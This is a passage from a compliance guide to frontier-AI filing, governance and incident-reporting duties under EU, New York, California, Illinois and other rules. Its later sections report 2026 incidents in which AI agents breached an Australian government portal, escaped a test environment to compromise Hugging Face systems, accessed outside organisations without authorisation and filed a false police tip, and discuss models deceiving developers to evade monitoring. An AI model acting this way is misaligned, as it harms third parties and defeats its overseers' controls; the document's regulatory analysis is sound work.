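| 1 February | Managers approve pre-training | None yet; the EU's two weeks begin | Chief executive |
| 15 February | | Last day to notify the Commission | EU compliance manager |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | None | Head of training |
| 15 March | | Last day to confirm the safety framework | Chief risk officer |
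| 22 March | | Last day to give it to the AI Office | EU compliance manager |
| 25 March | Total reaches 10^25 | None; the EU's heavier duties begin as it passes | Chief risk officer |
| 14 May | | Statements to New York and Illinois; framework on the website | General counsel |
| 17 May | Managers approve post-training | None; the company becomes a large frontier developer | Chief executive |
| 30 May | Post-training starts | None | Head of training |
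| 12 July | Staff begin extensive use | Risk review beforehand | Chief risk officer |
| 1 August | Total reaches 10^26 | None | Head of training |
| 17 August | | First summaries of internal risk to New York and California | Chief risk officer |
| 15 September | Release | Transparency report; Model Report; EU documentation and data summary | Launch manager |

The company must file statements in New York and Illinois before 17 May because the managers' decision that day, with training already under way, makes it a frontier developer. The managers should make their approval conditional on confirmation that both statements are on file.

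The European notification gives a total of 3.6 × 10^25, which is out of date after 17 May. Article 52 doesn't appear to require a second notification just because the estimate has tripled. Sending the AI Office the new figure would still be prudent, especially since the Office encourages informal contact with providers during training.

The date of the first internal-risk summary is less certain. New York's Act requires summaries every three months but doesn't specify when the first three months begin. Counting from 17 May gives 17 August, the cautious choice, while counting from the July risk review would give October. A developer can propose another reasonable schedule in either state. In New York the office has to agree to it, but in California the developer only has to specify it in writing. It would make sense to settle the New York dates first and then use them in California.

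### If the plan already included the total

If the managers had approved both stages on 1 February, the company would have intended to pass 10^26 from the start. Its legal position would then change on 1 March, when pre-training begins.

| Filing | Post-training approved on 17 May | Both stages approved on 1 February |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | By 15 February, giving 3.6 × 10^25 | By 15 February, giving 1.1 × 10^26 |
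| Statements to New York and Illinois | Before 17 May | Before 1 March |
| Safety framework on the website | By 17 May | By 1 March |
| First summaries of internal risk | By 17 August | By 1 June, if there is an assessment to summarize |
| Documents due at release | 15 September | 15 September |

The state filings are now due 11 weeks earlier. This puts the deadline for the published framework two weeks before the Code's deadline for confirming the European one. A company that wants to use one framework for both must therefore finish it by 1 March.

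In both versions, the days when the total reaches 10^25 and 10^26 do not determine any filing deadline. A company that waited for those days would file late in every jurisdiction. It would notify the Commission by 8 April, up to 52 days after the deadline. If it had planned the full total from the start and filed in New York on 2 August, it would have gone 154 days without a disclosure statement. At $1,000 a day, the penalty could reach $154,000, plus the company's share of the office's costs.

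Splitting its approvals lets a company register later only if it really hasn't decided whether to do the full run. If it had reserved chips in January for 70 days of post-training, or its researchers had described the full run in their planning documents, a regulator could use those records to show that it intended the larger total all along. A company that leaves the decision open should record what it expected at the time and why.

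### How schedules go wrong

Separate teams often keep separate compute logs. Suppose the pre-training team records 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a team working on mathematics and code records 4.2 × 10^25, and a team teaching the model to use software records 2.8 × 10^25. The total is 1.06 × 10^26, so the model has passed 10^26 even though no single team is near it. It is a warning sign if nobody can produce a single total for the pre-training run and everything built on it. The company can also check its logs against its chip bill. If it has paid for far more computing time than the logs show, some work is probably missing from them.

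Extending a run leaves much less time to react. If the company in the calendar had planned only 60 days of post-training, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^25 on 28 July. Extending the run by ten days would take the model to 10^26 by the end of 1 August, four days later. The company would become a large frontier developer even sooner, as soon as it approved the extension. The infrastructure team will usually learn of a possible extension first, when researchers ask to keep chips past the end of their reservation. That request should go to whoever handles the filings before anyone grants it.

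Retraining an older model can look like a small project. A company might add 1.5 × 10^25 operations to a model it trained in 2026 with 9 × 10^25. The new training alone is less than a sixth of the state threshold, but the state definitions also count the original training, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, just over the threshold. Engineers can spot retraining in the training settings because the run loads existing weights. In the EU, the original notification should still cover the retrained model, though the company may have to update the Model Report.

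Moving a release earlier shortens the time for every document due that day. Suppose a competitor's launch persuades the company to release on 18 August, 11 days after post-training ends, instead of 15 September. The Model Report could follow by 8 September if the AI Office allows the full 15 business days, but the transparency reports have no such extension. An August release could also breach the company's own framework if it promises outside experts more time with the finished model. The launch in China probably couldn't move with the others, because the filing there takes months. The first sign of an earlier release is often an app-store submission, a press embargo or a customer contract with an earlier date than the one in the compliance calendar.

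A merger can change a company's status without any change to its models. Suppose that on 1 June 2027 a frontier developer with $300 million in 2026 revenue joins a group that had $400 million. On the most natural reading of New York's revenue test, the developer becomes large on the day the deal closes, because the combined 2026 revenue is $700 million. The developer could argue that the two companies weren't affiliates in 2026, so their revenues shouldn't be added together. The Act doesn't settle this, so filing before closing is safer. The warning sign is a buyer's request for financial records or a draft of the new ownership chart. Deal teams usually work in secret, so the compliance staff may not hear of the merger until the company announces it, unless the deal team's checklist includes a question about whether either company is training a frontier model.

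## Using existing management duties to meet the filing duties

A developer that has to make these filings can usually take most of the required information from its existing records. The filings mainly let outsiders see the developer's internal work and rarely replace it. New York and California can also penalize a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework.

### What a developer probably has already

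| Management duty | Law, standard or promise |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Law for large frontier developers in California, and from January 2027 in New York and January 2028 in Illinois; a promise by companies that sign the EU Code |
| Technical documentation | Law in the EU, with an exemption for some open-source models |
| Management system under ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard |
| Risk management on the NIST framework | Voluntary guidance |
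| Security controls | Law in the EU for models with systemic risk; in New York and California, part of the safety framework |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires policies, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside body can certify that a company meets it. The certificate covers the management system, not the models, so a certified company can still release an unsafe model.

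The same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and offers no certificate. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adapts the framework to foundation models and assigns each task to whichever company has the information or ability to do it. On that principle, a developer would test its model for dangerous capabilities, while a hospital that built a triage assistant on the model would test the assistant and ask the developer for any information it lacked.

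Neither document proves that a company has complied with the law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, only harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal create a presumption of conformity. Even the Code of Practice doesn't create one, though providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance.

A voluntary standard can become binding through a safety framework. The state laws require a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. Suppose a company's framework promises a yearly internal audit under ISO/IEC 42001, and the company skips one. No law requires that audit, but the company has arguably broken its own framework, which is a violation in both New York and California.

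For technical documentation, companies that follow the Code's transparency chapter complete a standard Model Documentation Form. They share information from it with the AI Office and companies that build on the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission considers that chapter relevant to all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

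### What a safety framework must contain

New York's law lists ten topics that a framework must describe in detail, and Davis Polk's summary of California's law covers the same topics. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides similar material between a framework, which describes the company's methods, and a Model Report on each model.

| What the framework must describe in New York and California | Closest match in the EU Code |
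|---|---|
| 1. How it incorporates standards and industry best practice | Framework must be state of the art |
| 2. Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Framework: risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk |
| 3. Measures to reduce the risks | Framework: measures needed at each tier. Model Report: measures taken and their limitations |
| 4. Review of risks and measures before release or extensive internal use | Model Report: why and how the company decided to proceed |
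| 5. Use of outside assessors | Model Report: their available reports, or the reason for using none |
| 6. Updates, and what counts as a substantial modification | Framework: how the company updates it |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Model Report: the security goal and how the company meets it |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Separate commitment on serious incidents |
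| 9. Internal governance | Framework: who holds each responsibility |
| 10. Risks from internal use, including a model evading oversight | Model Report: how the company uses the model, including to develop or oversee other models |

The European documents have to go further in several places. The Model Report must include the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user's first message), at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and an outline of the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. It must also identify foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold. For example, if a company considers the risk of cyberattacks acceptable because its model can't run programs, giving the model a tool that runs them would undermine that case.

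The range of risks also differs. New York's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU Code also covers risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A chatbot that gradually worsened the mental health of thousands of users might therefore fall under the EU Code but not New York's definition.

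One framework can serve both systems if it covers the wider European range of risks and adds what the states require, such as the company's test for a substantial modification. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework matched to the EU Code, with headings for resources, risk culture, incident response and record-keeping (METR, 2025). But the American states might enforce any extra commitment a company publishes. A company could keep its forecasts and other material that only the EU requires in an annex for the AI Office, since the EU Code requires it to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It isn't clear whether a state court would treat such an annex as part of the framework.

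### Which document serves which filing

| Internal document | Filing it can serve | What the developer still has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Training plan and compute log | Notification to the European Commission | Short account of the estimate |
| Ownership records | Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | List of past and present owners; three contacts |
| Safety framework | Published framework in the three states; framework for the AI Office | Forecasts and other European additions |
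| Test results and risk assessments | Transparency reports; Model Report; results for South Korea | Public summaries; detailed case for release in the EU |
| Assessment of risk from internal use | Summaries for New York, California and Illinois | The summaries |
| Technical documentation | Information for the AI Office and business customers | Little, if the company uses the standard form |
| Training-data records | EU public summary; data checks for the Chinese filing | The EU template; sampling results for China |
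| Existing content-safety tests | Chinese generative AI filing | Most of the tests, including the question sets and keyword list |

The Chinese filing needs the most new work because its 31 risks differ so much from those in an American or European framework. For the European filings, the Code reduces some duplication. A provider can refer in its Model Report to information it has already sent the AI Office. It can also write a single report for several models if it can't explain its risk management for one without the others. Small and medium-sized companies can leave out some detail.

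A list matching existing work to each requirement shows a company what is missing. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI mapped its safety, security and transparency work to the Code shortly before EU enforcement began. The list is more useful if it gives the name and date of the document that meets each requirement, because a general statement such as "testing covers this" is hard to check a year later.

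### Who is responsible under the EU Code

Commitment 8 of the EU Code requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. A company that follows the arrangement below is presumed to have done this properly, though other arrangements can also comply.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it | In a smaller company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or independent body | One board member can take the lead |
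| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | The same |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners, and assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | At least one executive |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | Head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | The board reviews the process periodically |

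This arrangement makes the head of research responsible for the risks that research creates, but leaves the monitoring to an executive who has no stake in a launch. A company that makes its head of product the chief risk officer loses that separation, and it can't rely on the presumption unless it is small enough to use the simpler version.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a safety team that has to borrow chips from the research team may not be able to finish its tests if the company brings a release date forward.

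Under the same commitment, a company must promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples of good signs include leaders explaining the framework to staff, people challenging decisions openly, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A survey is only weak evidence, especially in a small team where people doubt that their answers are anonymous. An auditor would learn more from a record of the concerns staff raised and what managers did about them.

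The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU published on 28 October 2026, interprets Commitment 8 by analysing its wording, context and purpose and comparing it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for implementing all three parts of the commitment (responsibilities, resources and culture) and provides a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities. It concentrates on the responsibilities because it finds that they need the most clarification, not because resources or culture matter less. A company can use the checklist when it next revises its framework, but the study doesn't amend the Code.

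### Three decisions in one company

The New York company in the worked calendar needs to decide who checks its compute figure, who signs its notification and who can stop the model's release. The EU Code doesn't assign these roles to specific job titles, so the arrangement below is one workable option.

The head of training, whose department has the plans and logs, should produce the compute estimate. The chief risk officer's team should then make its own estimate from the number of chips and the hours booked. If the head of training gets 3.6 × 10^25 operations and the risk team gets 3.4 × 10^25, the company can file. If the risk team gets 6 × 10^25, someone has probably left out part of the training or misread the utilisation, and the two teams need to find the mistake within the two weeks. Internal audit should later check that the logs covered every team.

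The EU compliance manager can sign the notification under written authority from the general counsel. A deputy should have the same authority and a working electronic signature, in case the manager is away at the two-week deadline. The signatory should keep the estimate and the risk team's check with the filing, to show what the company knew when it filed.

Stopping a release is harder to arrange because the chief executive and the head of product both want to launch. The EU Code requires the company to base its release decision on whether the systemic risks are acceptable, but it doesn't give anyone a veto. The company could let the chief risk officer block a release and allow only the board's risk committee to overrule that decision.

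If the published framework contains the veto and the chief executive launches the model over the chief risk officer's objection without going to the committee, the company has broken its framework. New York's attorney general could then seek a penalty. If the framework only requires the chief executive to "consult" the chief risk officer, the same launch may comply. In either case, the AI Office would learn how the company made the decision, because the Model Report must describe it.

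### What filing adds to internal duties

The duties in New York's RAISE Act add to those under other laws, so a developer can't use its disclosure statement to avoid them. In Europe, notification comes with more internal work. China is the clearest exception, since a filing there may spare a developer the expert stage of an ethics review.

Registration in the narrow sense adds little to internal governance. New York's disclosure statement contains no safety information, and a developer's liability for breaking its framework comes from the separate duty to publish and follow one. California imposes that liability without a register. New York's register mainly lets officials find out whom to ask about a developer's framework.

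Before these laws, a company that ignored its own framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a consumer-protection case. Now the state can penalise the breach even if nobody was harmed or misled. Davis Polk advises companies to treat their published frameworks as regulatory requirements.

New York bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. If a spokesperson relies on a test register to say that outsiders tested every model, and the register turns out to contain an error, the company may have a defence, but a much weaker one if nobody had checked the register. Press releases and interviews therefore need the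 same checks as the framework.

New York's office sees only the public version of a framework unless it adopts a rule requiring more. Companies that sign the EU Code give the AI Office their unredacted framework and can redact their Model Reports only where national security law requires it. Such a company could therefore hide a test threshold from the public, giving a reason, while still showing it to the AI Office.

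The RAISE Act imposes no general duty to keep evidence that a company followed its framework, apart from the five-year rule for redacted material. The EU Code fills much of this gap. A company must keep detailed records of a model's design, tests and safety measures for at least ten years after release, and must track its key risk management decisions. For the model released on 15 September 2027, the ten years end in September 2037. Staff will have left by then, so the records should make sense to someone who wasn't there.

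**Whistleblowers.** California's law bans retaliation against staff who work on catastrophic risk. According to Davis Polk, it also bars employment contracts from preventing safety reports, and requires companies to tell employees about their rights every year and keep records of their acknowledgements. Employees can sue, but only for a court order and their legal fees, so someone who loses a year's pay may need another law to recover it. The protection also seems to exclude staff in other roles, such as a salesperson who happens to see an alarming test result.

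In the EU, a general directive protects whistleblowers, and the EU Code lists yearly reminders and freedom from retaliation as examples of a healthy risk culture. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so a company operating in all three places would do best to give every employee and contractor the same internal reporting channel and written protection.

### How well published frameworks match practice

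Most assessments from 2025 examined companies' documents rather than their practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the EU Code's rules on release decisions and responsibilities with the published policies of eight developers. It lists a framework for five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

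The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* looked for passages in company documents that matched the safety measures in 16 commitments, whose numbering differs from the final Code's. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. It presents these passages as evidence of precedent, not of legal compliance.

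CSET, however, finds that the EU Code's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice. Both findings can be true. If five companies each follow a different part of the Code, every part has a precedent but no company follows all of it. A passage in a company document can also cover the same subject as one of the Code's measures but commit the company to much less.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses more detailed criteria, including an executive risk officer, an internal audit function, a board committee on risk, and a strong risk culture. It tests whether the framework includes each item, so a company could do well by describing an audit team it never hires, or do badly because its framework doesn't mention a good team it already has.

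These assessments can find gaps in a document, but they can't show how often companies break their promises. That would take evidence from inside the company, which auditors in Illinois will see from 2028. The EU Code requires companies to do a version of this check themselves at least every 12 months after release. They must assess whether they have followed their frameworks, list any failures with the reasons, and plan how to fix problems that could recur. The AI Office can ask for such documents.

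Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that even full access might not be enough. Companies decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. One company might stop after a model fails a hacking task 20 times, while another might keep trying for a month with better tools. Both could report that the model failed. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. Companies would remain free to make them, but outsiders could compare the choices and the companies' frameworks more easily. Officials would still have to check that companies described their choices honestly. Hungary has proposed the more direct method of placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

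### Public bodies and their AI inventories

Public bodies that run AI projects often have to keep inventories of them. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires most federal agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list. An agency that runs 30 projects on one foundation model lists 30 uses, but the list doesn't register the model or replace any filing by its developer. The agency will still need documentation from the developer so that it can describe the projects and their risks accurately. A public body that trained its own frontier model probably wouldn't have to register in New York, because the RAISE Act's definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations.

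## Keeping filings current and reporting incidents

After making its first filings, a developer must keep them accurate and report certain serious events, sometimes within a day. The updates are mostly predictable. Incident reports are harder because the developer must quickly decide whether an event meets a legal definition. The best-known incidents of 2026 probably didn't meet the American definitions.

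### Routine updates

| What changes or falls due | Where | What the developer does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material fact in the disclosure statement | New York | Renews the statement | No number of days set |
| Material change to the safety framework | New York, California | Publishes the new version and its reasons | 30 days |
| Any confirmed update to the safety framework | EU, for companies that signed the Code | Sends it to the AI Office | Five business days |
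| Assessment of risk from internal use | New York, California | Sends a confidential summary | Every three months, or on another schedule |
| Facts in a filing for a public service | China | Reports the change | 10 working days |

New York and California don't define a "material" change to a framework. Giving outside testers less time would almost certainly count, while correcting a job title would not. If a company that has signed the Code confirms a material change on 1 June 2027, it must give the change to the AI Office by 8 June and publish it by 1 July. The state laws don't specify which version binds the company between confirmation and publication. An attorney general could argue that the published version does, so a company should publish a weaker rule before relying on it.

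Under the Act's text from the New York State Senate, the quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its frontier models. A developer that made no assessment in a quarter could argue that it has nothing to send. But it would still have to follow its own framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks, so skipping assessments could itself be a violation. Sending a short note when there is nothing new to report would prevent a dispute over a missing summary.

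A useful summary would describe what the model could access inside the company, which tests the company ran, and whether the model ever bypassed a control. The summary may be the only way a state learns of events too minor to count as critical safety incidents.

### What counts as an incident

New York's Act defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
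- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last of these doesn't apply if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. California's definition is the same, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four matching categories for Illinois.

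These definitions leave out some serious events. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft to any of the three states. It also wouldn't have to report that its model had broken into 200 companies and caused $900 million in damage, unless someone was injured or the model had also deceived its developer.

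The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

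The EU's definition is wider because it can cover a single injury or serious damage to one company's property. It is also vaguer, and DLA Piper notes that industry has criticized its undefined terms. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, the Code of Practice doesn't settle the criteria for reporting either.

The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, which aren't mentioned in the Act's definition of a serious incident. But under the Code's glossary, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that it has to report a breach only if the breach also caused one of the harms in the Act. The Commission could reply that the deadline would make little sense if breaches alone didn't count. A company that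 signed the Code would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

### Deadlines and when each clock starts

| Where and status | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | DIGIT |
| Illinois, start date unclear | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe it happened | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
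| California, in force | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| The same three states | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovering the risk | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code, in force for signatories | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
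| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | Same | Same |
| South Korea, proposed | Incident under the draft notice | 24 hours for the first report | Learning of the incident | Ministry of Science and ICT |

The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reports among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028, but the Act takes effect a year earlier. A developer that has to report to New York in 2027 could send Illinois the same report rather than work out which date applies.

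In New York, a developer can't extend the reporting deadline by taking longer to decide whether an incident has occurred. If an engineer finds convincing evidence at 9 a.m. on Friday and the incident committee doesn't meet until Tuesday, the safe deadline is still 9 a.m. on Monday. The Act doesn't settle whether an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, so staff need a way to reach the person who files reports, including at weekends.

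The 24-hour warning goes to whoever can protect people, such as the police. A developer should still send the ordinary report to the state's AI authority, because the laws don't clearly excuse it from doing so.

In the EU, the reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, which can be long after the event. If a cyberattack seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power company on 3 May, and the developer learns on 20 May that its model probably played a part, its report is due on 22 May. A provider that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed deadline, but the Act still requires it to report "without undue delay".

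The first EU report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and what the company recommends the authorities do. If the company doesn't yet know something, it can say so in the report. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must send a final report that analyzes the causes. For example, if it first reports on 9 October 2027 and resolves the incident on 15 November, an update is due by 6 November and the final report by 14 January 2028. The company must keep the records for at least five years.

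The Commission has published a template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm also suggests that the template should show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so a company would be wise to state this in its reports.

New York and California can each decide to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of compliance with their own. A developer would have to declare that it was using this option and, in New York, send the state a copy of every federal incident report. There is no binding federal rule of this kind yet.

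### Which reports stay confidential

California and New York both exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. New York's exemption for the summaries appears to cite the wrong section, 1421 instead of 1422, which contains the duty to send them. A journalist could try to use the error to obtain the summaries, though the legislature's intention is fairly clear.

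Confidential reports can still reach the people who enforce the law. New York's office must consider sending reports and summaries to the attorney general. California's law, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, lets officials pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. Both states' laws also let members of the public report incidents, so a company attacked by someone else's model can file a report itself.

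In Europe, the public can learn that a developer has reported an incident even when the report's contents aren't published. In September, the Commission told journalists which incidents OpenAI had and hadn't formally reported.

### Three incidents of 2026

The first incident was the OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, which the government learned of only in September. Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report such a breach. California's law was in force, but nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI. OpenAI therefore probably didn't have to report the breach to California. It probably didn't have to report it to the EU either, because no serious harm is known to have occurred there. If California's duty had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the breach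 to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it would not have had to tell the Australian government.

In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's definition again seems not to cover the event, because it caused no known injury. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the AI Act required OpenAI to report it, but may not require developers to report future incidents. The Code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have been five days.

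OpenAI did report the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But in August the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported that Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, had complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI published the post before it filed the report. The filing date doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the deadline.

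The third case is Anthropic's report of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal. In July, one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

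None of the American or European definitions appears to cover that tip. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it may not be a frontier model. California encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold but doesn't require them to.

The state and EU incident rules also don't require a developer to notify organisations harmed by its model. The Australian government and the Philadelphia police were both in that position. A developer's own procedure should therefore cover any unauthorized action on someone else's system, whatever the damage. Staff would tell the affected organisation first, then check each law and record why they did or didn't file a report, in case a regulator later questioned the decision.

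Two other OpenAI incidents show how uncertain the European duty is. On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws, and it filed no formal report. In the other incident, its agents used a German-language website as a message board. According to Euractiv, OpenAI didn't report this incident, but Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may have filed one report the Act didn't require.

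### What the Commission has asked since

After its general requests in August, the Commission demanded information about these incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests covered the Hugging Face intrusion and a second case, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

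The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. According to Uuk, its November questions covered the number of incidents, the companies' responses, and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission can fine the companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

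The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code strengthens the Commission's case, because signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. But the Code can't extend the Act, so a court would have to decide how far the exemption goes.

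### Whether to widen the definitions

The case for wider definitions is that a minor incident can reveal the same fault as a disaster. If a model escapes a test, the developer's controls don't work, even if the model does little damage. Aviation has relied on confidential reports of near misses for decades for this reason. The EU Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, yet it requires companies to report near misses only as background to a serious incident. The Commission is now asking OpenAI and Anthropic for a count of incidents, which it would already have if the reporting duty were wider.

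The main objection is that authorities would receive more reports than they could read. If 15 developers each reported ten unintended actions a week, an authority would receive 7,800 reports a year. Reading them at two hours each would take about ten full-time staff, a quarter of the AI Office's safety staff in spring 2026. Staff could miss a serious warning among trivial ones. Developers might also look less hard for problems they would have to report.

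Separate deadlines would answer much of this objection. Developers could report theft of model weights and unauthorized access to other people's systems within days, and list less serious events every quarter. DIGIT could perhaps use its rulemaking power to add that list to the quarterly summaries that large developers already send it.

California's first annual incident figures are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. They will help a little, but a very low count could mean that serious events are rare, that developers aren't reporting them, or that the definition excludes most of them.

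## What registration achieves and what it costs

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will each keep a list of large frontier developers, but neither list will describe the developers' models. Early proposals for AI registers would instead have created a confidential record of what each model is and can do, which officials could use to work out what rules they needed.

### The case for a register

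*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called for governments to register models slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March. Developers would tell a secure government office about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. No model would have to pass a test. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, giving customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

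They argued that officials who relied on what companies volunteered couldn't judge whether warnings of catastrophe were realistic. A register would help officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls, and build up expert staff before anyone had to decide on stricter rules. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares AI models with electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the products that run on it. She places the threshold at the limit of what the government knows, whether or not danger begins there. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 operations, so the original threshold would have been a little over twice the EU's current one and about a fifth of the American states'.

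McKernon and colleagues worked out the details of a registration scheme in 2024. Developers would register a model before deployment and check the entry twice a year, and related models could share an entry. A developer that didn't comply would pay a percentage of its annual turnover. Hadfield is one of the paper's four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so agreement among the three proposals is weak evidence that the idea is sound.

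Besides the food, device and chemical registers described earlier, the 2024 paper takes as models the US registry of products containing nuclear material and the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. These systems do much more than list names. Inspectors check what the laboratories have disclosed, and the government runs background checks on key staff. Chemical companies in the EU must supply toxicological data, and the EU can restrict a substance that poses significant risks. If such systems prevent harm, it may be mostly because of inspections and restrictions, and the proposed AI register would start without either.

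### What New York can learn from its list

| Information | 2024 proposal | New York's disclosure statement | Other New York source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and contacts | Yes | Yes | None needed |
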